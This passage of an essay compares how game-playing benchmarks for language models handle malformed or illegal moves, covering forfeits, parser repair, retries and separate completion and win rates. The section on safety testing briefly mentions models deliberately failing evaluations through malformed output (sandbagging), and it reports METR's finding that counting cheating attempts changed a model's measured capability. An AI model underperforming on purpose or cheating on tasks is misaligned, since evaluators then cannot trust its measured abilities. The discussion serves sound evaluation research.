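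A strict rule is therefore easier to defend if the harness explains what is wrong with the format. Kolasani and colleagues' harness does this by restating the accepted actions. Game Arena's designers withhold the reason for a rejection so that the model has to recover through its own reasoning. This makes sense for illegal moves, where an explanation would help the model play chess, but less sense for notation errors, where it would only clarify the instructions.

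Designers can also check whether their choice of syntax matters. *Disentangling generalization and memorization* asked for each move in two standard notations within the same reply and evaluated both.

### One rule for every model

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer games to human or AI judges because judges are subjective and often inconsistent. On Game Arena, all models in a given game use the same harness and play under identical conditions, and rankings depend only on results such as wins, losses and chips won. Counting an unreadable reply as a failed attempt extends this approach to formatting, because nobody has to guess what the model meant.

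Guessing the intended move can be difficult even when a reply contains a good one. Suppose a model writes "e4 looks natural, but d4 is safer" and stops. A parser that takes the first move it finds will play e4, while one that takes the last will play d4, so the parser's designer has made part of the decision. If the designer has adjusted the parser to one company's models, competitors' models may not get the same help.

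*M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests models in games that mix cooperation and competition, gives a score of zero to any episode with missing or invalid actions. Its stated reason is to keep scoring "conservative and reproducible". The rule is conservative in the sense that an unreadable action can never earn points. The benchmark also offers a milder option, which multiplies the score $S$ by a compliance factor:

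$$S \leftarrow \kappa S, \qquad 0 < \kappa \leq 1.$$

With $\kappa = 0.8$, for example, a format violation would reduce the score by a fifth. But someone has to choose $\kappa$, and different values could favour different models. Setting $\kappa$ to zero is also a choice, but it is at least simple to publish and apply.

On Game Arena, a strict rule seems to do little harm to the best players. In chess, the best-performing Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, and GPT-5.2 typically needed fewer than one. The two lowest-rated models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

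These counts combine format errors with illegal moves, but most of the retries more likely came from trouble following the board than from misunderstanding the notation. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half, whereas a model that had misunderstood the notation would probably fail from the first move. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorised openings also help to keep early errors low.

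Models can also score well under a strict output grammar. *ROSE* (2026) tests whether models that process images can turn what they see into correct actions, and an answer must be grammatically valid to pass. GPT-5.5 still passed 89.7% of the tasks that required clicking, and most of its errors involved the wrong number of clicks rather than malformed output.

The same rule can still burden some models much more than others. Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Kimi K3 faced identical conditions in each comparison, but which one came out ahead depended on the interface. Publishing the rule lets others reproduce the result, but the rule may still favor one model.

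### An incentive to fix the problem

Developers tend to improve whatever a benchmark rewards. If an unreadable move loses a game, better formatting is an easy way to gain rating points. If the harness instead silently plays a default action, as in the competition's Prisoner's Dilemma, developers may not notice the format errors.

The winning team in the competition's three-game track, In2AI, shows what training can achieve. According to *MINDGAMES*, the team started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The training handled invalid actions as follows:

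1. A validator checked each reply for the required reasoning template, the action format and the rules of the game. If it found a violation, it ended the game and recorded the type of failure.
2. Another program used the record to determine which player was responsible. It also calculated more detailed rewards than a win or a loss, such as the share of rounds won in Colonel Blotto.
3. A filter removed steps that offered nothing to learn from. For example, if a Codenames player gives a valid clue but their teammate's guess is unreadable, nobody can tell whether the clue was any good. The filter removed the clue but kept the unreadable guess, which received a penalty.
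4. A final program passed rewards back to the actions that had led to each result. Good actions earned less credit in lost games than in won games.

The third step matters because a simpler system might have penalised the clue-giver for a teammate's mistake. With the failure record, training could penalise the reply that caused the problem.

In the final stage, the model caused no forfeits in 98 games of Colonel Blotto and four in 69 games of Codenames, all from illegal clues rather than format errors. The team finished first in both divisions of the track, ahead of entries built on GPT-5. With only 98 games of Colonel Blotto, a true forfeit rate of up to about 3% in that game is still plausible.

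These results show that a small model can learn to avoid invalid actions, but not that the penalties alone produced the improvement. In2AI also trained the model against a range of much larger models, including GPT-5, and adjusted its text-generation settings for each game. Two other teams in the small-model division matched its record in Colonel Blotto by different means:

| Team | Method | Forfeits caused in Colonel Blotto | Forfeits caused in Codenames |
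|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | Reinforcement learning with penalties | 0 of 98 | 4 of 69 |
| STARS | Constrained decoding and generated code, no training | 0 of 105 | 17 of 69 |
| RLGaming | Training on recorded games | 0 of 243 | 6 of 69 |

In2AI did better than STARS in Codenames but led RLGaming by only two games. Isolating the effect of the penalties would require training the same model in the same way without them.

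Training for the right format can also fail. Odyssean's model forfeited 77 of 79 games of Colonel Blotto, even though the team had randomly varied the instructions to keep the model from depending on one prompt format.

Another risk is that developers teach a model one syntax instead of a general ability to follow formats. The competition's teams knew the syntax in advance and could practise it over thousands of games. Training on several interfaces might produce a broader skill. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B on about 300,000 steps of computer use, about 10% of which covered multiple harnesses. Its average score across the 126 versions of the harness rose from 63.19 to 68.30, and it improved with every type of interface and output format. The gain was modest and may partly reflect better computer use in general. To reward the broader skill, benchmark designers could change the syntax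 between rounds and explain the new one in the prompt, so developers could not train for it in advance.

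## The case for repairing the output or letting the model try again

Penalties for unreadable output give developers a reason to train better models, but they are less useful to a researcher who wants to know what an existing model can do. If a model has found a winning move and a few lines of code would make its reply readable, a loss reflects the interface more than the model's play. On this view, the failure is a measurement error, and the evaluator should correct it by repairing the reply or asking the model again.

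### A low score can hide an ability

The argument matters most in safety testing, where evaluators test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but writes its commands in the required form in only one run out of ten. If its format errors are unrelated to whether it can solve a task, a strict evaluation will score it at about 6%, and its developer may conclude that it is safe to release. Anyone who then writes a short script to fix the commands will have a model that solves 60% of the tasks.

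Evaluators call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation". METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for it. People may modify a model after it is released or stolen. Users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, some of which will work better than the evaluator's. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping most of the ability, and malformed output would be an easy way to fail.

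The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests models, takes a similar position. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes avoiding underestimates of risky abilities as a key priority, and its checklist covers finding and fixing "egregious failures". It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. That figure covers better prompts, tools and other techniques, so it does not show how much formatting alone matters.

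AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives an example closer to format errors. AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises and examined the 6,390 transcripts. It instructed the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two did so on fewer than half of their turns. AISI warns that trouble with tools may not reflect a lack of ability. The low rate of tool calls doesn't show how many more exercises these two agents could have solved, but it is a good reason to check whether trouble with tools lowered their scores before trusting them.

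Game scores can mislead in the same way. A model that lies convincingly in Secret Mafia but writes its votes in the wrong format will score badly, and a reader could conclude from the score that the model is poor at deception.

### Which failures an evaluator should fix

METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small amount of training or a software change would fix it on almost any task. Its examples include "Failure to follow simple formatting correctly". The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the output and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option makes little sense in a game, because making a readable move is far from enough to win.

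METR calls other failures "real" because they have no obvious fix. For example, a model may reason incorrectly about a technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the conversation. In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators to try to reduce such failures on practice tasks, but to count them in the final score.

METR suggests distinguishing spurious failures from real ones by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake. A spurious failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. The format errors that Odyssean's model made in Colonel Blotto probably meet both conditions. A chess move that leaves the king in check fails the first, because correcting it takes someone who can play chess.

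Some failures are the evaluator's fault. METR always counts a failure as spurious when the prompt gives the wrong syntax for a tool or when an incorrect token limit stops the run early. The Colonel Blotto prompt with quotation marks around its sample move is close to the first case. Limits that work as intended can also affect results. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual compute caps changed the measured capability of agents.

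METR advises evaluators who have several versions of a harness to use the one that performs best, which conflicts with the principle that every model should face the same interface. In *ZEROSUMEVAL*, a framework for games between models, Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend optimising the prompts for each model separately. A comparison is then fair if evaluators put equal effort into each model's prompts, even if the prompts differ. In the desktop tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, letting Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Kimi K3 each use the interface that suited it better would shrink the gap between their scores to about six points.

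METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses. When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them or tested whether its categories of failure are valid. It also says that evaluators should not use discretionary reruns to lower a score, because a large drop would suggest that someone was gaming the test. This one-sided rule suits safety testing, where the main worry is that a model has a hidden ability. In a ranking, a higher score for one model can lower the rank of others, so the organisers need to set the rules for reruns before they see any results.

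### Recovering a move from the text

The mildest repair is to normalise the notation by rewriting different forms of the same move into one standard form. A program could add the missing brackets to A7 B7 C6, or remove the quotation marks that caused one Colonel Blotto player to lose a match. This is safe as long as two different moves never turn into the same text. In chess, ignoring capital letters would break that condition, because Bxc4 is a capture by a bishop, bxc4 is a capture by a pawn, and both can be legal in the same position.

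A lenient parser searches the whole reply for a move. Suppose a model playing Colonel Blotto writes, "I considered [A10 B10 C0] but choose [A7 B7 C6]." Both allocations are legal. A parser that takes the first match plays the rejected allocation, while one that takes the last match plays the chosen one. If the opponent also plays [A7 B7 C6], the rejected allocation wins the round by taking fields A and B, while the chosen one ties all three fields. The model would therefore do better with the parser that misread its reply.

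Taking the last match usually works because a decision tends to come at the end, but it fails if the model writes, "I choose [A7 B7 C6] over [A10 B10 C0]." Taking the first match fails if the model starts by repeating the prompt's sample move, [A4 B2 C2], because that weak move then counts as its choice.

Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, measured how much lenient parsing changes results. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, is a trading-card game against a program that evaluates each legal move by simulating random continuations. More simulations make the program a stronger opponent. They compared two parsers:

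- The strict parser looks for a single move between a start marker and an end marker, and the text must match a legal move exactly.
- The soft parser searches the whole reply for the last mention of a legal move and tolerates small differences in spelling.

If a parser finds no legal move, the harness plays a random one. The approximate win rates were:

| Model | Simulations per candidate move | Strict parser | Soft parser |
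|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 20% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 5% | 15% |

Both parsers fall back on random moves, so the improvement suggests that the moves the soft parser recovered were better than random. Alrashed and colleagues conclude that smaller models often have a valid strategy but fail to follow the format. The size of the effect is less certain, because their full results list somewhat different win rates for strict parsing (15.4% and 6.9% for Qwen3-235B, and 7.8% for Qwen3-30B). By those figures, soft parsing roughly doubled the smaller model's win rate instead of tripling it.

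Strict parsing may also exaggerate differences between languages. Qwen3-32B followed the format 89.2% of the time in English and 76.8% in Arabic. Alrashed and colleagues report that its win rate was 47.4% lower in Arabic in relative terms, and 31.7% lower when they considered only successfully extracted moves. If so, about a third of the gap came from formatting. But the size of the original gap is unclear, because their full results give both languages a 17.5% win rate at a difficulty where a chart shows 21.5% and 11.2%.

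Tolerating spelling differences is fairly safe in TCG-Bench, which has only about 3.5 legal moves per turn. It would be riskier in chess, where Nd2 and Nd4 differ by one character and a knight on f3 can often make either move. Alrashed and colleagues themselves warn that soft parsing makes scores depend on a model's writing style and that other matching rules could change the results. They release both settings.

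Searching only for legal moves can also hide a rule violation. If the Colonel Blotto player writes, "I considered [A10 B10 C0] but choose [A7 B7 C7]", the chosen allocation is illegal because it spends 21 units. A parser that skips illegal moves will instead submit the allocation that the model rejected. The parser should therefore identify the move the model chose before checking whether it is legal.

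### Asking the model again

A retry avoids most of this guesswork because the model supplies the intended move itself. In the simplest version, the model is told only that its reply was rejected. This often corrects a random slip but does little for a model that has misunderstood the format. Explaining the error helps more in that case. Alyahya and colleagues' chess game gives models several chances to correct both notation errors and illegal moves. Their framework also feeds errors back to the model so that failures they call "forgivable" do not end the game.

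Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026), in *GPTNT*, describe a more elaborate set of rules. Their benchmark uses the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. A reply may include free-form reasoning and must contain exactly one action in JSON. The harness handles flawed replies in three ways:

1. It silently repairs minor errors, such as slightly broken JSON.
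2. If the reply has a larger flaw but the action is still recoverable, the harness carries out the action and mentions the flaw on the model's next turn. This applies, for example, when the model leaves out its reasoning or adds text after the action.
3. If there is no usable action, the harness skips the turn and later tells the model why. This includes replies with more than one action, so the harness never has to choose between them. It also includes readable actions that are impossible, such as pressing a button whose label is not on the screen.

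Parekh and colleagues don't allow immediate retries. In the main version of the game, the bomb's timer keeps running while the models generate text, so the feedback arrives on the next turn with a new image of the bomb. They found that directive wording, such as "produce a valid action", led models to repeat the failed action instead of responding to the new situation. They therefore describe the error in the past tense: "The response you generated caused you to skip your previous turn." Their sample message then tells the model to include an action in its response, so making clear that the old turn is over may matter more than avoiding instructions altogether. They give no figures for the effect of the wording.

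In chess or Colonel Blotto, the position stays the same during a retry. After a format error, the evaluator wants the same move in the correct form, so it makes sense to ask the model to rewrite it. A general request to try again could prompt the model to choose a different move. After an illegal move, the model needs a new one, so the harness should use different messages for the two kinds of error.

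Even a neutral message can mislead a model. In early trials of GPTNT, the software returned "Final response processed" after every action, and models consistently treated this as confirmation of success. After a wrong action, a model would often hallucinate a green light on the bomb and congratulate its partner while the timer ran down.

Repairing minor errors also makes a low score more informative. None of the five models in GPTNT defused any of the ten main bombs in real time. Because the harness repaired what it could, minor syntax errors are unlikely to explain these failures, although the models may still have lost some time to skipped turns.

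The most intrusive method is to have a second language model read the reply and extract the move. This model could handle "seven, seven and six", or a decision spread over several sentences, but it might also supply a good move where the reply contains none. To reduce this risk, an evaluator can hide the board from the second model, allow it to answer "no move", and require it to quote the player's stated decision. If the move is still unclear, the evaluator can let the player try again.

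### Discarding invalid games

Some evaluations discard any match with an invalid action and play another. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for ten games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, a simple form of poker and Breakthrough, in which players race their pieces across a board. Each pairing played until it had 50 valid matches, in which both players made only legal moves. If this took $N$ matches, the completion rate was $50/N$.

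Every model had an average completion rate of at least 90%, which Duan and colleagues took as evidence that the prompts worked and the models could follow instructions. But the rates were much lower in some games. CodeLlama-34b completed only 58% of its Breakthrough matches when the prompt asked it to think first, so the evaluators needed about 86 matches to get 50 valid ones. Without that request, it completed 89%, and they needed about 56. A comparison of the two prompts therefore partly reflects how many matches the evaluators discarded under each.

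Discarding games favours models that fail in difficult positions. Suppose a model plays 100 games. Half stay simple, and it finishes all of them and wins 40. The other half become complicated, and it would win 10 of those if it could finish them. But it makes an illegal move in 30 of the complicated games, and the evaluator discards them. If the remaining 20 are typical, it wins four of them. Its win rate is then 44 out of 70, or 63%, instead of 50% over all 100 games. Replacing the discarded games with new ones doesn't help, because the model will keep failing in the same kind of position. Opponents who are good at creating such positions also lose credit for it.

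Publishing the completion rate, as Duan and colleagues did, at least lets readers see where discarding matches could affect the result. At a completion rate of 98%, the evaluator discards about one match in 51, which can hardly change the result, but at 58% the discarded matches could change it a great deal.

A retry from the same position is usually better than a new game, because the difficult position still counts toward the score. If the model only wrote its move badly, it can correct the mistake and play on. If it has lost track of the board, it will probably play a poor move or run out of attempts, and the loss will count. Discarding the game makes more sense when the failure is unrelated to the position, such as a server crash.

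### When repair becomes choosing the move

Critics can object that a harness can help so much that it plays part of the game. For example, if a chess model writes Nf3 when two knights can reach that square, a harness that picks the better knight is making a chess decision for the model.

A reasonable limit, based on METR's test for spurious failures, is to accept a repair only if someone who cannot play the game could make it. They could add a missing bracket, or see that "I considered this but choose that" means the second option. They could not tell which knight the model meant, so in that case the harness should prompt the model to clarify. Saving the original reply next to the repaired move would let others check that the evaluators kept to this limit.

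Evaluators can also misjudge which failures are spurious. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that fixing failures during a test can overestimate a model's ability if some of them were real. For example, a model that has lost track of a chess position may ramble until it reaches the token limit, which looks like a format error but is caused by weak play. The timing of the errors can help to distinguish real failures from spurious ones, as with the retries on Game Arena.

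How evaluators classify runs can greatly affect the result. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, reports an example involving cheating rather than formatting. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

A model that does well after repairs may still be of limited use without them. *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation* looked at 18 real programming tasks and found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that people could not easily use as it was, partly because of problems with formatting, test coverage and general code quality. Formatting here means code style, so the parallel with game moves is loose. But someone who plans to use a model without a repair step needs to know how it performs without one, while a safety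 evaluator needs to know what the model could do if someone added one.

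## The case for reporting valid play and playing strength separately

An evaluation that reports two numbers can serve both users who won't repair a model's output and safety evaluators who will. The first is the completion rate, the share of games that finish without a forfeit or technical stop. The second is the conditional win rate, the share of those completed games that the model wins. A single score mixes whether a model can play to the end within the rules with how well it plays when it does.

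### Splitting the win rate

In a two-player game without technical stops, either the players complete the game, the model forfeits or the opponent forfeits. The model never wins when it forfeits and always wins when the opponent does, so

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{complete})\,P(\text{win}\mid\text{complete}) + P(\text{opponent forfeits}).$$

Against an opponent that never forfeits, such as a chess engine, the last term is zero and the win rate is the product. Against other language models, the last term can be most of the win rate. In the *MINDGAMES* logs, one agent won about 73 games of Colonel Blotto, 71 of them through forfeits.

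The evaluator also has to decide how to score games that reach the move limit. In chess against a random opponent, GPT-4.5 had no instruction failures but reached the limit in about 91% of its games. Its completion rate is 100% if those games count as completed draws and about 9% if they count as failures.

DeepSeek-R1's games against the same random opponent show what separate reporting adds. Kolasani and colleagues gave it a score of 32.3%, which matches its results if a draw counts as half a win. The percentages correspond to 31 games, of which it lost 18 through instruction failures, won seven and drew six. It therefore completed 42% of its games and scored 77% in those.

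Kolasani and colleagues also tested a combined system, in which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 Mini proposed replies and GPT-4.1 wrote the final one. None of its games stopped early, and it scored 62.9% overall, almost double the score of DeepSeek-R1 alone. In completed games, however, it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 alone, at 63% compared with 77%. The difference could be chance, since DeepSeek-R1 alone completed only 13 games, but there is no evidence in these results that the combined system chose better moves.

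Completion rates need clear definitions. Next to the score, Kolasani and colleagues publish a column called "Game Duration", which they describe as the percentage of games that completed naturally. For DeepSeek-R1 it is 62.4%, but if 58% of its games ended in instruction failures, at most 42% could have completed naturally. The column probably measures something else, such as how far the model got through a game on average.

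Evaluators can apply the same split to single moves. *ChessArena* reports unreadable replies, illegal moves and move quality separately. In the mode where about half of o3's replies were unreadable, about 97% of the readable ones contained a legal move. Nearly all of o3's invalid actions in that mode were therefore format errors rather than illegal moves.

Across *ChessArena*, more games ended because a model could not give a legal move (31.1%) than by checkmate (25.2%). *ChessArena* describes these as shares of the decisive games, but they are more likely shares of all games, because they add up to 56.3%, which is about the share of all games that were decisive.

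If the harness replaces invalid replies with a default action, every game finishes and the completion rate is uninformative, so the evaluator can report the share of valid replies instead. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose harness recorded invalid replies as defections. Recorded cooperation declined over the rounds, but cooperation among valid replies stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. Without separate data on valid replies, the recorded decline could be mistaken for a loss of trust between the models.

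The choice of default can greatly change the recorded behaviour. Let $v$ be the share of replies that are valid and $p$ the share of valid replies that cooperate. Recorded cooperation is $vp$ if the default is to defect, and $vp + (1-v)$ if the default is to cooperate, as in the NeurIPS competition. With $v = 60\%$ and $p = 90\%$, the same replies give a cooperation rate of 54% if the default is to defect and 94% if it is to cooperate.

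### A score that multiplies the two

*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark to separate the two abilities, also combines them again. It tested models on cooperative games with words and simple pictures, and in most runs one model played both roles. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other has three guesses. A program called the Game Master acts as both harness and engine. It aborts the game if a player still gives no valid move after a set number of further prompts.

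For each game, the benchmark records the percentage of episodes that the players finished and the average quality of play in those episodes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A Taboo episode earns 100 points if the first guess is right, 50 if the second is, 33 if the third is, and zero otherwise. If $\bar{p}$ is the average percentage finished across the games and $\bar{q}$ is the average quality, the overall score is

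$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{100}.$$

Multiplying the share of games a model finishes by the quality of its play can give the same score to models with different problems. A model that finishes 90% of its games with a quality of 40 gets 36 points, and so does one that finishes 40% with a quality of 90. The first needs to play better, while the second may only need help with the format.

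Near-ties of this kind occur in the published results. The table includes two models from the first version and two from *clembench-2024* (2024), a later version whose scores are not comparable with those of the first. The averages for Claude and GPT-3.5 come from their published results in each game.

| Model | Episodes finished | Quality | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 74.8% | 49.6 | 37.06 |
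| GPT-3.5 | 85.9% | 43.1 | 37.02 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40.95% | 41.02 | 16.80 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 63.69% | 24.19 | 15.41 |

The smaller Qwen model scored slightly higher overall, although it failed to finish almost 60% of its episodes. The larger model finished far more episodes but played much worse in the ones it finished.

For a single game, the product equals the average quality with every aborted episode counted as zero. This no longer holds when the benchmark averages across games before multiplying. Claude finished no episodes of the drawing game, so it has no quality score there, and its published clemscore can be reproduced only by leaving that game out of the quality average. Counting each aborted episode as zero and then averaging over the seven games and variants would give Claude 37.9 and GPT-3.5 35.3, so the near-tie in their published clemscores depends partly on whether the benchmark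 averages or multiplies first.

The separate figures can also show what to fix. In the drawing game, GPT-3.5 finished 97.5% of its episodes with a quality score of 60, while GPT-4 finished 77.5% with a quality score of 89. Chalamalasetti and colleagues examined some of GPT-4's failures and found that it had put the instructions for several turns into one reply. GPT-4 evidently understood the drawings better and mainly needed to send one instruction at a time.

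The percentage of episodes finished reflects rule violations as well as formatting errors. For example, a Taboo episode is aborted if the clue uses a forbidden word. Chalamalasetti and colleagues suspect that models struggle with this kind of negative instruction.

Later versions keep the same approach. *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024) treats the benchmark's result as two scores for each game, the average of each score over all games, and the product of those averages. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, describe a version with 14 text games and five that include images. The software still saves every metric and condenses them into one clemscore that developers can "conveniently" report.

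*First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (Huq and Madhyastha, 2026) used the two factors to measure what each stage of training achieved. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, first on complete records of successful games and then on single turns from those games, giving more weight to short, clean replies. For the final version, they added 1,000 turns graded by a larger model and 100 examples of malformed replies to correct.

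| Version | Episodes finished | Quality | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.57% | 41.70 | 11.91 |
| Complete games | 85.60% | 53.46 | 45.76 |
| Single turns added | 83.77% | 63.65 | 53.32 |
| Graded and corrected examples added | 83.30% | 68.57 | 57.12 |

The complete games tripled the share of episodes finished. The later steps improved the quality of play but barely changed that share, even though some of the new examples were about formatting. A reader who saw only the clemscore could not tell these effects apart.

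The first increase in quality is harder to interpret than the later ones, because the original model's score covers a much smaller and possibly easier set of episodes. Each version also comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable.

### A statistical model with two parts

On an open leaderboard, models play different games against different opponents, so simple percentages are hard to compare. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, a paper at NeurIPS 2025, addresses this with a statistical model of two-player games. One part of the model covers premature endings, such as timeouts or repeated invalid moves, and the other covers wins, draws and losses in the remaining games. The paper calls the ability to avoid failures "reliability" and the ability to win valid games "proficiency".

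Both parts share a low-dimensional skill space, which means that a few numbers describe each model and each game. A simple model of this type, which need not match the framework's own equations, illustrates the idea. Give model $i$ a short list of skills $\mathbf{s}_i$, and give game $g$ two lists of weights, $\mathbf{a}_g$ for finishing and $\mathbf{b}_g$ for winning. Then, leaving out draws,

$$P(i \text{ fails in } g) = \sigma(c_g - \mathbf{a}_g \cdot \mathbf{s}_i),$$

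$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ in } g \mid \text{no failure}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{b}_g \cdot (\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{s}_j)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $c_g$ reflects how easy it is to fail in the game. Keeping track of a chessboard could have a large weight in both lists, because it helps a model find legal moves and choose good ones. Copying a syntax exactly might matter only for finishing. So the two abilities can be related without being identical.

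The framework uses about 38,000 TextArena matches with 57 models and 30 games, including some matches with human players. The 57 models form 1,596 possible pairs, which makes 47,880 combinations of a pair and a game. The data contain less than one match per combination on average, far too few to estimate a separate win rate for each. With skills shared across games, a result in one game also helps to estimate a model's performance in others.

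Researchers can use the estimated skills to rank models, compare their strengths and weaknesses, or predict their performance on other tasks, such as solving math problems. These predictions could also test whether separating proficiency from reliability is meaningful. If proficiency reflects reasoning, it should predict math performance better than reliability does.

For TextArena's skill profiles, Guertler and colleagues estimate each skill from a weighted average of a model's scores in the relevant games. Forfeits lower those scores and therefore the skill estimates, whereas a two-part model can attribute forfeits to reliability.

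However, the framework counts both timeouts and invalid moves as premature endings, so a model on a slow server could appear unreliable even if it always follows the format.

### Recording who caused a failure

A completion rate doesn't show which player's errors ended the unfinished games. *MINDGAMES* therefore publishes five counts for each leading agent:

| Column | Games it counts |
|---|---|
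| Clean | No player made an error |
| Caused | The agent made at least one error |
| Witnessed | An opponent made at least one error |
| Self-forfeit | The agent made a fatal error |
| Opponent-forfeit | An opponent made a fatal error |

A fatal error ends the game or removes a player, while the engine corrects other errors or allows a retry. A game in which both sides make errors counts as both caused and witnessed, so the columns can overlap.

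In Colonel Blotto, all recorded errors are fatal, so a reader can calculate the terms in the win rate formula directly from the counts. The completion rate is the number of clean games divided by the number of all games. The conditional win rate is the agent's wins minus the opponents' forfeits, divided by the number of clean games.

This doesn't work in Secret Mafia, where many recorded errors have no effect on the game. Even a fatal error removes only one player, so the agent's team may still win after the agent forfeits. An evaluator would have to measure how often teams win after each kind of forfeit, instead of assuming that they never win after their own player forfeits and always win after an opponent does.

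In the Codenames results, the "opponent" columns probably include teammates. Each leading agent's clean, self-forfeit and opponent-forfeit games add up to its total number of games, leaving none for forfeits by its teammate, and the field for opponents' names in the released data covers all other players. If the columns do include teammates, some of these forfeits were losses for the agent, and subtracting them all from its wins would be wrong. A separate column for teammate forfeits would solve this.

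*MINDGAMES* recommends that future benchmarks, at a minimum, distinguish clean games from games with failures, publish both forfeit rates next to the leaderboard scores, and treat the choice of metric as an important design decision. It also recommends separate results for each role in games such as Secret Mafia, where the mafia players have an advantage.

*MINDGAMES* suggests two warning signs: errors in more than about 30% of games, and failed games that typically end before half their expected length. If both are present, a high rank should be read as a sign that an agent survives other players' failures, not that it plays well. The thresholds come from only four games, so they should be treated as a rough guide.

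The competition's organisers also released the MindGames Reference Set, a fixed group of opponents that rarely forfeit. It contains three agents for Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and four for Secret Mafia, all from the small-model division. A new agent plays 198 games against them on a fixed schedule that balances seats and roles, while the reference agents keep their old ratings. The software then reports the new agent's rating, win rate, total reward, results by role and the five error counts, and treats none of them as the main score.

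Reliable opponents make the opponent-forfeit term small, so the win rate depends more on the new agent. The reference agents caused no fatal errors in 1,061 games of Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But 615 of those were Prisoner's Dilemma games, where the default action makes a forfeit impossible, so only the 446 Colonel Blotto games are evidence of their reliability.

The reference agents are less reliable in Codenames, where they caused errors in 6% to 25% of their games. One of them is also the new agent's teammate, so the new agent can lose because its partner gives an illegal clue.

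### How failures bias the conditional win rate

The conditional win rate leaves out unfinished games, so it can favour models that fail in difficult positions, just as discarding invalid matches does. It can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose two models each play 50 simple games and 50 complicated ones against an opponent that never forfeits:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple games finished | 50 | 50 |
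| Simple games won | 40 | 38 |
| Complicated games finished | 50 | 10 |
| Complicated games won | 15 | 2 |
| Completion rate | 100% | 60% |
| Conditional win rate | 55% | 67% |

Model B plays worse than Model A in both simple and complicated games. It wins 76% of the simple games it finishes, compared with A's 80%, and 20% of the complicated ones, compared with A's 30%. Its overall conditional win rate is still higher because it doesn't finish most of the complicated games, so they are excluded from its average.

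A short derivation gives the size of the bias. Let $c$ be the probability that the model finishes a given kind of game, and $w$ the probability that it wins if it does. Averaging over all kinds of game, in the proportions in which the model meets them, the conditional win rate is $E[cw]/E[c]$. The win rate without any failures would be $E[w]$, assuming that the unfinished games would have gone like the finished ones of the same kind. The difference is

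$$\frac{E[cw]}{E[c]} - E[w] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c,w)}{E[c]}.$$

For Model B, the covariance is 0.112 and the average completion rate is 0.6, so the bias is about 19 percentage points. The bias is zero if $c$ and $w$ are uncorrelated, and a given covariance produces a larger bias when fewer games finish. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that retries on Game Arena mostly came later in games, so evaluators should not assume that failures are random.

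The bias can also go the other way, even if every move carries the same risk of a format error. Suppose a model loses half its games in 20 moves and wins the other half in 60, and each move has a 2% chance of an error that forfeits the game. It will finish about 67% of the quick losses but only 30% of the slow wins. Its conditional win rate will be about 31%, compared with 50% if it made no format errors.

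In the first version of clembench, Vicuna-13B, an early open model, scored a perfect 100 for quality in Taboo, while GPT-4 scored 76. But Vicuna finished only three of its 59 episodes, two with common target words and one with a word of medium frequency. GPT-4 finished about 95% of its episodes, including nearly all of those with rare words.

Even without bias, the conditional win rate is less precise because it uses fewer games. The 30 games of Colonel Blotto in the reference set's schedule give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. If an agent finishes only 12 of them, the margin grows to about 28 points.

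Publishing a range would make these limits easier to see. At worst, the model would have lost every game that it forfeited, and at best it would have won them all. If opponents never forfeit, its win rate without failures must therefore lie between

$$P(\text{complete})\,P(\text{win}\mid\text{complete})$$

and that product plus $1-P(\text{complete})$. For Model B, the range is 40% to 80%, so its results cannot show that it is stronger than Model A, which won 55%. At a completion rate of 98%, the range would be only two points wide, and the conditional win rate would be a good guide.

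### Turning two numbers into a ranking

If one model has both a higher completion rate and a higher conditional win rate than another, and neither figure is badly biased, the two models are easy to rank. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much each figure matters to the user.

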